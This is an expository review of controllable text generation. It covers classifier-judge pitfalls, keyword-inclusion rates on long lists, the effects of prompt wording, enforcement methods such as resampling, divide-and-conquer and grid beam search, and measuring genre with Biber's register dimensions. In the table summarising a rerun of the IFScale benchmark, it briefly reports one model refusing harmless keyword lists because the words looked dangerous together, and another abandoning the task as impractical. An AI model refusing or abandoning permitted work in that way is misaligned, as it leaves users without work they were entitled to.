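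CBART edits a text by inserting and replacing words until it contains the keywords. It nearly always succeeded, but its text was less fluent than LLaMA-2's, scoring 9.7 on SLOR, a measure of fluency, compared with 12.2. Measuring only whether the keywords appear would miss this difference.

Averages cause a similar problem when a request has two conditions. Lorandi and Belz asked for a sentiment and a topic together, and counted how often a majority of the classifiers found both:

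| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 82.6% | 52.2% | 67.4% | 43.9% |
| Falcon 40B | 65.8% | 39.3% | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| Multi CTG | 50.1% | 24.9% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The study's discussion names PPLM as the best system here, but these figures put Prior CTG slightly ahead. Multi CTG, an earlier method from Prior CTG's developers, shows most clearly why the average misleads. Random guessing between two sentiments and four topics gets the sentiment right 50% of the time and the topic 25%, an average of 37.5%, but gets both right only 12.5% of the time. Multi CTG's results match those figures almost exactly, so it showed no sign of control, yet its average could be mistaken for partial success.

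If a share $s$ of outputs has the right sentiment and a share $t$ the right topic, the share with both can lie anywhere in this range:

$$\max(0,\; s + t - 1) \;\le\; \text{both} \;\le\; \min(s, t)$$

If a request has two conditions and 75% of outputs satisfy each one, between 50% and 75% satisfy both. Finding the exact share requires checking whether each output satisfies both.

### New scores beside the published ones

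For six of the systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their scores with those the original papers reported for the same prompts. This gave eight pairs of scores, and the new score was lower in five. Prior CTG fell from 99.7% to 91.6% for sentiment and from 97.8% to 89.7% for topic. CAT-PAW's topic score rose from 49.1% to 76.5%, although the new figure covers only Science/Technology. The correlation between old and new scores was 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

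Much of the weakness in the correlation comes from one system, DExperts, which fell from 95.4% to 50.5%, about what guessing would give. DExperts steers a language model by adding the difference between the token scores of a positive and a negative model, multiplied by a strength setting, alpha. Lorandi and Belz list alpha as 0, which would switch the steering off. Without DExperts, the correlation over the remaining seven pairs rises to about 0.74. The evidence that published scores depend on the choice of judge is still good, but the study also shows how easily someone rerunning another team's code can get a setting wrong.

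### PPLM against CTRL, with people as judges

In 2019, Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with CTRL using human judgments. For each of the five topics that CTRL had a code for, they gave both systems 20 neutral openings, such as "In summary". Annotators saw one text from each system, without knowing which was which, and said which fitted the topic better. They could also answer "both" or "neither". Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority answer.

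PPLM's texts were on topic 56.0% of the time and CTRL's 50.0%. For sentiment, CTRL's texts matched the target 76.7% of the time and PPLM's 70.0%. These differences are small given that CTRL generated only 100 texts for topic and 30 for sentiment, where its lead amounts to two texts. PPLM also had an advantage because it generated several candidates and kept the one it scored highest, while CTRL generated only one.

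The results for each topic say more. The GPT-2 and PPLM columns come from a separate round of comparisons in the same study:

| Topic | GPT-2 without control | PPLM | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 5.2% | 54.2% | 100% |
| Politics | 20.0% | 69.4% | 50% |
| Science | 24.4% | 61.7% | 40% |
| Computers | 8.3% | 64.4% | 35% |
| Legal | 6.7% | 40.6% | 25% |

CTRL's adherence averaged 50% but ranged from 25% to 100% across topics. GPT-2 sometimes wrote about some of these topics without any instruction to do so, so CTRL's 40% for science overstates the effect of the tag.

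Human and classifier ratings differed sharply in this study. A classifier labeled 96.6% of CTRL's texts as having the requested sentiment, while the annotators accepted 76.7%. For a GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to write positively, the classifier's figure was 77.8% and the annotators' was 13.3% (26.7% in the appendix). The classifier had to label every text positive or negative, so neutral texts would often count as successes. The annotators could choose "neither", and they could also choose a more enthusiastic text from PPLM over a mildly positive one.

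### How broken text can get a good score

A classifier also assigns labels to text that makes no sense. Bing and Shao tested a steering method on the restaurant reviews, trying to control sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense. For one combination of the four, the benchmark's official classifiers gave the output an average score of 64.2%, well above the 42.5% expected from guessing. But the text was nonsense, with a perplexity of about 1,181, roughly 27 times that of text from a working version of the method.

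The classifiers tended to label broken text as negative, male and in the present tense. The test asked for a negative review of an American restaurant, written by a man in the present tense, so three of the four labels matched the request by chance. On the other 39 combinations, the same method averaged 41.3%, about what guessing would give. The gender score of exactly 100% in every run and the extremely high perplexity were signs that the success was false.

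### What a sound test needs

A test should also run the same model on the same openings without a tag. Suppose the model turns 60 of 100 openings set in old houses into horror stories without a tag, and 70 with a horror tag. Control effectiveness is then 70%, but the tag has added only ten percentage points. Lorandi and Belz included no such baseline for topic, so it is hard to tell how much of each score came from the openings.

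Tests should also pair each tag with openings that suggest something else, because a matching opening can lead the model to produce the expected text even without the tag. Dathathri and colleagues tried mismatched pairs, such as the opening "The potato" with the topic of religion. They had to make the steering two or three times as strong as usual, and they published samples but no success rate. Under the topic "Space", a text about a pizza restaurant repeated the word "space" over and over. A keyword count would score this text highly, so tests with mismatched tags need to check quality too.

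The judges should have different training data from one another and from the system under test. They also need a way to reject a text that fits none of the labels. Researchers should compare the judges' labels with human labels on the system's own outputs, since accuracy on human-written news or reviews is a poor guide to accuracy on broken text. If the test covers several genres, reporting results for each one can reveal a judge that defaults to one label.

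An evaluation should count an output as a success only if it is both readable and follows the tag. If 80% of a system's stories are horror and 80% are readable, the share that are both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. For a keyword tag, the equivalent measure is the share of all outputs that are readable and contain every keyword.

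## Whether requested keywords appear, and how to enforce them

A model that includes each requested keyword 98% of the time sounds reliable, but the misses add up over a list. If each keyword succeeds or fails independently of the others, a list of ten comes out complete in 82% of texts and a list of a hundred in 13%. With a probability $p$ for each of $k$ keywords, the formula is

$$\text{all-keywords rate} = p^k$$

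To include all ten requested keywords in 95% of texts, a model can miss only about one keyword in 200. With a hundred keywords, it can miss only about one in 2,000.

The formula assumes that misses are independent. Using it to predict long lists from short ones also requires $p$ to stay the same as the list grows.

### Whether misses come together

Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025), in *GPT's Devastated (2) and LLaMA's Content (2)*, had GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 write sentences that conveyed an emotion and included three common keywords, such as "finals", "semester" and "math". They ran LLaMA-3 at reduced numerical precision to save computing. They matched keywords by dictionary form, and coverage was 97.8% for GPT-4 and 86.2% for LLaMA-3. The table compares their results with what would be expected from those two figures under independence.

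| Keywords in the sentence | GPT-4, observed | GPT-4, if independent | LLaMA-3, observed | LLaMA-3, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 0.3% |
| One | 0% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| Two | 6.4% | 6.3% | 11.6% | 30.8% |
| All three | 93.6% | 93.5% | 78.1% | 64.1% |

GPT-4's results match the prediction, but this is a weak test. Its coverage is so high that the all-keywords rate could not fall below about 93.4%, even if every miss were in a different sentence.

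LLaMA-3 included all three keywords more often than its coverage suggests, because many of its misses fell together in sentences with no keywords at all. Without those sentences, its coverage rises to 94.9%. If it missed each keyword independently, 85.5% of the remaining sentences would contain all three, close to the observed 86.0%. So LLaMA-3 seems to have sometimes ignored the list completely and otherwise dropped single words more or less at random. Regenerating the sentence may fix the first problem, while the second calls for adding the missing word to an otherwise fine sentence.

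### What happens as the list grows

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether $p$ stays constant. Its benchmark, ManyIFEval, adds between one and ten instructions to each of 216 writing tasks. Some instructions require or forbid certain words, and others set features such as the number of sentences or bullet points. A program checks whether each instruction was followed. The last column of the table applies the formula by taking the share of individual instructions followed and raising it to the tenth power.

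| Model | All followed, 1 instruction | All followed, 5 | All followed, 10 | Each followed, out of 10 | Predicted for all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 57% | 21% | 85% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 71% | 38% | 92% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 72% | 48% | 93% | 48% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 90% | 78% | 98% | 82% |

The prediction works well here because it uses success rates measured with all ten instructions present. When Harada and colleagues instead multiplied the rates for instructions given alone, the average error for ten instructions was 34 percentage points, compared with 2 points for rates measured together. So the misses are roughly independent, but the model is less likely to follow each instruction as more are added. The small GPT-2 that Sasazawa and colleagues fine-tuned on keyword lists shows the same decline. Based on its success rate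 for single keywords, all three requested keywords would appear in 15% of outputs, but they appeared in only 9.2%.

Lists of unrelated words are harder still. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, asked models that are now old to write a sentence containing every word in a random list of everyday words. GPT-3.5 included all the words 98% of the time when the list had three words, but only 13% of the time when it had fifteen. If the misses were independent, its success rate for each word fell from about 99% to 87%, since a constant rate would have produced all fifteen words about 90% of the time.

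Fifteen unrelated words in one sentence is an awkward request for a person too. Li and colleagues also tried longer texts with lists that had more reason to belong together:

| Task for GPT-4 | 5 keywords | 10 keywords | 15 keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe from given ingredients | 100% | 80% | 45% |
| Short paragraph from a table of facts about a person | 100% | 87% | 91% |

The recipes usually opened with a sentence that named the dish and a few ingredients. This helped with short lists, but with long ones the rest of the recipe often followed the opening sentence and left out the other ingredients. The biographical lists came from column headings, which describe facts biographies normally mention, so GPT-4 had to invent less to connect them.

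A word's position in the list also affected whether it appeared. Li and colleagues shuffled each list 20 times and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more likely to include words near the beginning, while the smallest LLaMA-2 model tended to include words near the end. The best position for a user's most important keyword therefore depends on the model.

### From 500 keywords to 5,000

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting et al., 2025) introduces IFScale, a benchmark in which models write business reports that must contain between 10 and 500 given words. The longest lists far exceed what anyone would put in a genre and keyword tag. With 500 words, the best of the 20 models tested included 68% of them.

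According to Kutomanov's summary of the results in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), reasoning models such as o3 were almost perfect up to a certain list length and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, while GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. With many keywords, most errors were omissions. The disadvantage for words late in the list was greatest at 150 to 200 keywords, and in still longer lists the misses were spread evenly again.

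Newer models passed these limits in less than a year. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a rerun of IFScale by Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems. The results for three of the original models resembled the published ones, but newer models included all 500 words, so Arize had to build a vocabulary of 10,000 words to find their limits. The test counted only exact matches.

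| Model | Keyword coverage | Other failures on long lists |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began to fall at about 750 keywords; only a little over half at 2,000 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half at 5,000 | Refused some lists, apparently because certain words together looked dangerous |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very high up to 5,000, then erratic | Used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
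| GPT-5.5 | 99% up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000 | Stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical |

Even 99% coverage of 5,000 keywords leaves 50 missing, so a report that includes every keyword would be very rare with a list that long. For a tag with three or ten keywords, though, such models should seldom omit any. The test also made inclusion easier, because a report can be as long as its list requires. A single paragraph of a ghost story has much less room for ten unrelated words, so a high score on business reports doesn't guarantee success there.

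Long lists of mixed rules are much harder to follow than long lists of keywords. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules about required and forbidden words, text length, paragraph counts and exact openings or endings. By 80 rules, none of the models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, produced an answer that followed them all. Presenting the rules as a bulleted list, a table or plain prose made no difference. The result is compatible with Arize's, partly because Eliav counted only perfect answers, while Arize counted the share of keywords included. A single rule that a model nearly always breaks is enough to bring the perfect-answer rate to zero.

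Kutomanov ran his own experiment to express such limits in a standard unit. The model had to replace certain words in a meaningless text with others, so every rule was equally simple and a program could check each replacement. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. The model is small and dates from 2024, but the experiment shows that accuracy depends on how often the model has to apply the rules as well as how many there are.

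### The wording of the request

A tag such as "Keywords: lantern" names the word without saying how to use it. People often turn tags into full instructions, and the wording then has a surprisingly large effect. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 100 short factual or explanatory questions with a keyword that was not in the question and had to appear exactly once in the answer. They phrased this requirement positively, as a prohibition, and as something to avoid, and collected three answers from each model for every version.

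In the style of the study's instructions about word counts, the three versions for "lantern" might read:

- Use the word "lantern" exactly once.
- Do not use the word "lantern" more or fewer times than once.
- Avoid using the word "lantern" any number of times other than once.

All three ask for the same thing, but the models' success rates were very different:

| Model | Positive | Prohibition | Avoidance |
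|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 88.3% | 91.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.7% | 79.7% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 73.7% | 44.3% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.3% | 12.3% | 9.3% |
| Mistral Small | 62.3% | 29.7% | 8.3% |
| Average | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |

The averages don't show how much the models differed. Wording hardly affected the two Claude models, but GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small almost stopped using the keyword correctly when given the avoidance wording. GPT-4.1 mini did best with the positive wording and dropped to less than half that rate with the avoidance wording.

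Most of the extra failures were omissions. Across all seven models, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8% with the positive wording to 58.9% with the avoidance wording, while the share that repeated it fell from 7.5% to 2.5%. These figures include Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Zhan and colleagues left out of the main averages because its answers were unusually short in the other tests. Some models may have treated "avoid" as applying to the keyword itself, but Zhan and colleagues did not examine what happened inside the models.

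Negative words can't fully explain why models are sensitive to wording. In a related test on nine models, the instruction "Answer using exactly N words" succeeded 54.9% of the time, while a positive sentence with the number at the end succeeded only 36.7% of the time. For a strict data-formatting task, the avoidance wording did slightly better than the positive one. The safest approach for keywords is therefore to ask for the word directly and test the exact wording on the model that will receive it.

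Testing a model on only one wording of a task can overstate its reliability. According to Kutomanov, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gave models credit for a task only if they solved several close variants of it. Scores fell by as much as 61.8% relative to the usual test, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model.

### Keywords that conflict with other conditions

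A user who requests a keyword and a simple reading level may be asking for two things that pull apart. The conflict follows directly from the formula for the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Replacing a one-syllable word with the required keyword "refrigerator", which has five syllables, raises the Flesch-Kincaid grade of a 20-word passage by $11.8 \times 4/20$, or about 2.4 school years. In a 200-word passage, the same replacement adds only about 0.2. The model can compensate with shorter sentences and simpler words elsewhere, but a short text leaves little room for that.

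Requirements about the form of a text can also interfere with its content. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which models solved school arithmetic problems while following a rule about the form of their answers. The rule reduced one model's share of correct solutions from 93% to 27%. This is an extreme case and the rule was not a keyword request, but it shows why the presence of every requested keyword is weak evidence that the rest of the task went well.

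Some conditions combine easily. Choudhury and colleagues concluded that asking for an emotion did not noticeably impair keyword use, although they compared their results with an earlier study instead of running the same models without the emotion. Many keywords fit many moods, as "semester" can appear in a happy sentence or an anxious one.

### How a keyword request fails

Suppose a user wants a short horror scene with the keywords "lantern", "ferry" and "bark", and means the bark of a dog. These invented outputs show five ways to disappoint that user:

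| Failure | What the model writes | Does an exact-word check pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The lantern went out as the ferry reached the jetty. | No |
| Changed word form | The lantern went out on the ferry. Something barked below. | No |
| List at the end | The water was black. Lantern, ferry, bark. | Yes |
| Wrong sense | By lantern light, she saw bark floating behind the ferry. | Yes |
| Prose bent to fit | The ferry was a lantern, and its silence was a bark. | Yes |

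The second output fails an exact match, but it would probably satisfy the user and pass a check that compares dictionary forms. The last three outputs pass both checks, so a developer who rewards a model only for including the keywords would reward some of the worst texts in the table.

To discourage pasted lists of keywords, IFScale instructs the model not to simply repeat its constraints, but the scoring program checks only whether the keywords appear in the report. Arize had another model check the reports for coherence, but its published accuracy figures also measure only whether the keywords appear.

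Language models can be worse at including compound words than other words. Li and colleagues tested five-word lists drawn from 200 compounds, such as "jellyfish", and 200 other words. GPT-4 included 92% of the ordinary words but only 58% of the compounds, splitting the other 42% into their parts. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model included 74% of the ordinary words and 35% of the compounds. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is how models divide words into tokens, but they did not test this.

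Splitting a compound keyword can change what the text is about. Given the keywords "courthouse", "build" and "attract", one model wrote a fluent sentence about a basketball player who held a tournament on a court beside his house. The sentence contains both halves of "courthouse" but has nothing to do with law. A search for the whole word would catch this error, but a judge looking for loosely related words might miss it.

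A language model checking the list can also miss omitted keywords. On ManyIFEval, GPT-4o as a judge accepted 65.7% of answers to prompts with ten instructions, whereas the checking program accepted 21.3%. A string search takes less compute and is more accurate for checking whether a word is present. The judge is more useful for deciding whether the word has the intended meaning and fits the sentence.

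### Trying again

The easiest way to enforce a keyword list is to generate a text, check it, and try again if a word is missing. This is called resampling or rejection sampling. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $r$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^r$$

If each of ten keywords has a 98% chance of appearing, the chance $q$ that one attempt includes them all is 82%, and two attempts give a 97% chance of at least one complete text. With a hundred such keywords, $q$ falls to 13%, and it takes 22 attempts to reach 95%. Resampling needs no access to the model's internal scores. It also doesn't force words into unsuitable places, because every accepted text is one the model could have written on its first attempt.

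Repeated attempts at the same request are less independent than the formula assumes. LLaMA-3 included all three words from Choudhury and colleagues' lists 78.1% of the time on the first attempt, so three independent attempts should have given 98.9%. The actual figure was 85.0%, and ten attempts raised it only to 85.3%, so about one request in seven still failed. Some combinations of keyword, emotion and prompt evidently kept causing the same failure.

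More attempts did reduce the share of sentences that contained none of the listed keywords, from 9.2% to 1.9% over ten attempts. For the rest, a user would have to try something else, such as rewording the request or allowing a longer text.

Changing the decoding settings is less promising. Li and colleagues gave models lists of ten keywords and varied the temperature and two other settings that limit the choice to likely tokens. No setting changed any model's keyword coverage by more than about four percentage points. These settings affect how random the output is, but they don't specifically favor missing keywords.

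### Keeping what worked: divide and conquer

Resampling throws away a text with fourteen of fifteen keywords as readily as one with none. Li and colleagues' method, divide and conquer, keeps the partial success and asks only for what is missing. For the list "lantern, ferry, receipt, stapler", it works as follows:

1. The model writes a passage from the full list. Suppose it includes the lantern, the ferry and the receipt.
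2. A program finds that "stapler" is missing.
3. The model writes a new sentence from the remaining list: "A stapler lay open on the ticket counter."
4. The model merges the new sentence with the passage.
5. The process repeats until no words remain or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

A final check of the merged text is a sensible addition, because merging can also remove a word.

A simple calculation shows why this works better on long lists. Suppose a model includes each of fifteen keywords with an independent probability of 0.8. A single attempt then succeeds only 3.5% of the time, and five complete attempts give a 16% chance of success. With divide and conquer, each keyword needs to appear in only one of the five rounds. The chance that all fifteen do so is

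$$\left(1-0.2^5\right)^{15} \approx 99.5\%$$

The measured results roughly matched this description. With fifteen random words, the smallest LLaMA-2 model left out at least one about 96% of the time. Four extra rounds of divide and conquer reduced this to about 3%, while resampling helped only slightly. In the recipe test with fifteen ingredients, the share of the same model's outputs that included every ingredient rose from 5% to 98%, and GPT-3.5's share rose from 54% to 100%.

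Divide and conquer requires more calls to the model and may make the text less coherent. Li and colleagues had five volunteers rate 20 texts written by GPT-4o with the method and 20 without it. Average coherence was 4.88 out of 5 with the method and 4.94 without, and fluency was perfect for both. This is reassuring for GPT-4o, but it is little evidence about the smallest LLaMA-2 model, which needed the method far more. Nearly every rating was at the top of the scale, so the test also couldn't distinguish good prose from very good prose.

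With a strong model and a short list, repairs can add little computation because a program needs to request one only when a word is missing. Editing the existing passage also lets the model place the word where it makes sense. Adding a separate sentence about a stapler to a ghost story would include the required word but do little for the story.

### Steering the next word

Someone who runs the model directly can intervene before a keyword goes missing. Pascual and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation* (2021). Their method raises the scores of words whose meanings are close to the keyword's. It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two words' embeddings. If $s_i$ is the model's score for candidate word $i$, $e_i$ is its embedding and $e_w$ is the keyword's, the new score is

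$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \max\left(0, \cos(e_i, e_w)\right)$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how strong the push is. Suppose it is 5 and the keyword is "lantern". "Lantern" has a cosine of 1, so its score rises by 5. If "lamp" has a cosine of 0.6, its score rises by 3. An unrelated word such as "tax" gets no increase.

These additions have large effects because the decoder turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function. Relative to "tax", "lamp" becomes about 20 times as likely as before and "lantern" about 148 times. Raising "lamp" is useful even though only "lantern" counts, because a sentence about a lamp or a dark path creates a place where a lantern would be natural. Boosting the keyword alone might insert it in the middle of a discussion of taxes.

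At a fixed strength, the method makes the keyword more likely but doesn't guarantee it. To enforce the keyword, the decoder increases $\lambda$ as the text goes on without it, until the keyword outranks every alternative. The method needs no fine-tuning, and looking up the additions takes little time compared with running the model. If $\lambda$ is too high, the text may keep returning to lamps and lights, much as PPLM's text about a pizza restaurant kept repeating "space", or the keyword may appear where it is ungrammatical.

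### Searching for a text with every keyword

Grid beam search, introduced by Hokamp and Liu in 2017, gives a firmer guarantee. It builds on beam search, a decoding procedure that extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable few at each step. Ordinary beam search would quickly discard a text that contains an unlikely keyword. The grid version protects such texts by sorting them into rows according to how much of the list they have completed. For keywords that are each a single token, it proceeds like this:

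1. Start with an empty text in row zero.
2. Extend each partial text with likely next tokens. The results stay in the same row unless they use a required word.
3. Also extend each partial text with every keyword it has not yet used. The results move up one row.
4. In each row, keep only the few texts with the highest total probability.
5. Accept a finished text only from the top row, where every keyword is present.

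The search moves up one row for each token of a keyword, and it must finish any keyword it starts. The result will contain every keyword as long as the text has room for the whole list.

This protection takes more computing time. Ten single-token keywords require eleven rows, so a search that keeps five candidate texts in each row handles up to 55 at every step instead of five. In 2018, Post and Vilar reduced the extra computation by dividing a beam of fixed size among the rows. This keeps the work per step roughly constant, but each row has fewer candidates when the keyword list is long.

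The rows also bias the search toward placing easy words first. Suppose the keywords are "night" and "stapler". One partial text has used "night" and has a total log probability of −2, while another has used "stapler" and has a total of −7. Both are in row one, so the search ranks the first higher, even though it still has to add "stapler" to that text. With a long list of keywords, the search leaves the hardest words until the end and then has to insert them whether or not they fit.

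The comparison is fairer if each text's score includes an estimate of how much the remaining keywords will lower it. If "stapler" will lower the score by about 7 and "night" by about 2, the expected total for both texts is −9, and neither has an advantage because of keyword order alone. The search can then use "stapler" first if the scene is in an office, or "night" first if it is on a dark jetty. The estimate has to take the context into account, because a word that is unlikely at the jetty may become likely once the story reaches the ticket office. In 2022, Lu, Welleck and colleagues used a related idea in constrained decoding, looking several tokens ahead to judge whether a partial text was likely to satisfy the remaining constraints. Looking ahead requires extra runs of the model at each step.

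Even a perfect search guarantees only that the strings appear. The text can still use "bark" in the wrong sense, and the most probable text containing fifteen unrelated words may be as awkward as CBART's texts, which contain every keyword but are less fluent. Li and colleagues also point out that specialised decoding methods tend to be slow and complicated, and that they need access to the model's probabilities. Users of many commercial models don't have that access, so they have to resample or ask the model to repair its own text.

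## Whether the text fits the requested genre

A story can have a haunted house and a ghost and still not read like a horror story. These two invented passages both answer the tag "Genre: horror", in 25 words each:

> As Marta explored the haunted house, she grew more aware of how isolated she was, and each creaking floorboard added to the dread and anticipation.

> The old stairs creaked behind her. Marta stopped, and the sound stopped. She took one more step, and something behind her softly took one too.

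The haunted-house passage mentions the dread but explains it in the even tone of an assistant answering a question. The staircase passage has almost no horror words, yet many readers would find it more frightening.

Topic words such as "haunted" are the easiest part of a genre to supply. Plot conventions concern what tends to happen and to whom, such as footsteps that stop when the heroine does. Register is the grammar and vocabulary typical of a situation, and here it makes one passage sound like a story and the other like a report on a story.

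A genre's plot conventions can be measured. According to *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction* (2025), mystery novels have more circuitous plots than romances or science fiction, while romances end farthest from where they began. The requested genre also affects the characters in model-written stories, though not always as expected. In the model-written thrillers examined in *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), almost all the characters were coherent and transparent, so any suspense had to come from the plot or setting.

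A single judgment of genre combines all these layers. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), for example, has a judge score how well a text matches its genre as 0, 1 or 2. If a ghost story gets a 1, the score doesn't show whether the ghost was missing or the prose was wrong for the genre. A genre classifier's label has the same limitation.

### Counting grammar instead of ghosts

Linguists measure register with a method that Douglas Biber published in 1988, called multidimensional analysis. It works like this:

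1. Count 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, such as past-tense verbs, in every text of a large and varied collection.
2. Standardise each count, so that it shows how many standard deviations a text lies above or below the collection's average.
3. Use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find groups of features that rise and fall together.
4. Work out what the features in each group have in common, and name the group as a dimension.
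5. Place any text on a dimension by combining its standardised counts for that group.

Biber found six dimensions in a collection covering 23 registers:

| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, as in a chat between friends | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation, as in "over there" | Explicit reference |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral |
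| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot, as in speech | Tightly integrated |

Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns both belong to the narrative end of dimension 2. A simplified narrative score for the two horror passages can use just those features:

$$D = \sum_k \frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the passage's rate for feature $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the average and standard deviation of that feature's rate in the reference collection. The values in the last two columns of the table are invented.

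| Feature, per 100 words | Haunted house | Staircase | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verbs | 4 | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| Third-person pronouns | 4 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Nouns made from verbs or adjectives | 16 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

The haunted-house passage scores 0.5 for narrative (0 + 0.5), and the staircase passage scores 9.8 (5.3 + 4.5). The last row shows why. The nouns "exploration", "realization", "isolation" and "anticipation" present events as things, which is typical of dense, informational prose.

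Actual scoring requires longer texts, because a single verb changes the rates in a 25-word passage by four percentage points. The method also can't detect fear, so a story about a shopping trip could get the same narrative score as the staircase passage.

### Continuing human texts in English and Czech

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used Biber's dimensions to test 16 models. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human text and compared its continuation with what the human had written next. They used 500 English and 676 Czech texts from many genres, as they explain in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025). Base models, which have had only pre-training, continued the text without instructions. The researchers asked instruction-tuned models to continue "in the same manner and style".

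A human text changes as it goes along, so the researchers used that change as a yardstick. For each dimension $d$ they calculated

$$b_d = \frac{\text{average of } (v_{\text{human}} - v_{\text{model}})}{\text{SE}_d}$$

where $v$ is a text's position on the dimension and $\text{SE}_d$ is the standard error of the difference between the earlier and later parts of the human texts. They then combined the dimensions into one distance, $B = \sqrt{\sum_d b_d^2}$.

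In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts. It differed from them about as much as the two parts of the human texts differed from each other. An older base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, did especially well on dimension 3, where most models failed. Instruction-tuned models tended to shift toward informational prose and explicit reference. Narrativity and on-the-spot elaboration were easier to match, and most models changed them little.

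Fiction seems to suffer more than other writing. When Milička and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one that continues text and one that chats, the shifts on the first two dimensions occurred mainly in humour, general fiction, mystery and romance. Press and academic texts hardly shifted. But both versions had received instruction tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

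Czech results were much worse. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a distance of about 40, only slightly less than the worst models in English. The scale exaggerates this gap somewhat, because distances grow with the number of texts and dimensions, and the Czech analysis had eight dimensions. This would raise the Czech figures by about a third if the errors per text were equal. No base model wrote consistently usable Czech, so the advantage of base models has been shown only for English.

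These distances measure whether a model's style is right on average across a collection, so opposite errors can cancel out. A model that made horror too informational and legal notices too chatty could still score well.

### How instruction tuning changes the prose

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) also had models continue human texts. They started with 12,000 English texts, ranging from academic writing to television scripts, and asked for 500 more words of each in the same style, tone and diction. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives 2.1 times as often.

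The base versions of Llama 3 stayed close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions departed from them in much the same ways as GPT-4o. The base and tuned versions of each model share the same pre-training, so this is good evidence that instruction tuning causes the shift. Larger models were generally no closer to human style than smaller ones.

GPT-4o also used the word "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. Either word might suit a fantasy novel, but Reinhart and colleagues point out that both are conspicuous in genres where people rarely use them.

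This habit can be reduced. According to *llm style*, Reinhart's annotated reading list, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) greatly reduced the differences in Biber's features by fine-tuning models on real tweets. A developer with enough horror stories might be able to correct the register of a horror tag's output in the same way, though tweets are much shorter than stories.

### When the model gets only a description

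A 500-word opening gives a model a large sample of the wanted style, which a control tag does not. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, came closer to tag use with prompts that described a text's setting and content but included none of the text. For fiction, for example, the prompt told the model that it was taking part in an online writing forum and gave it a story idea.

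They tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Apertus, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The five registers were spoken conversation, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, online stories and BBC news. For each register they compared 600 model texts with 600 human ones, each about 400 tokens long, using all 67 of Biber's features. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is

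$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(H,H) + \overline{k}(M,M) - 2\,\overline{k}(H,M)$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 when two texts have similar features and close to 0 when their features are very different. The bars denote averages over pairs of texts, with $H$ for human texts and $M$ for the model's.

This measure also detects a lack of variety. Suppose a model always produces the same text, and its style is exactly the human average. The model's texts then have a similarity of 1 with one another. If their average similarity to human texts is 0.7, and the average similarity among human texts is 0.5, the distance is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.1, even though the model's average style is right. A large distance can therefore mean the wrong register, too little variety, or both.

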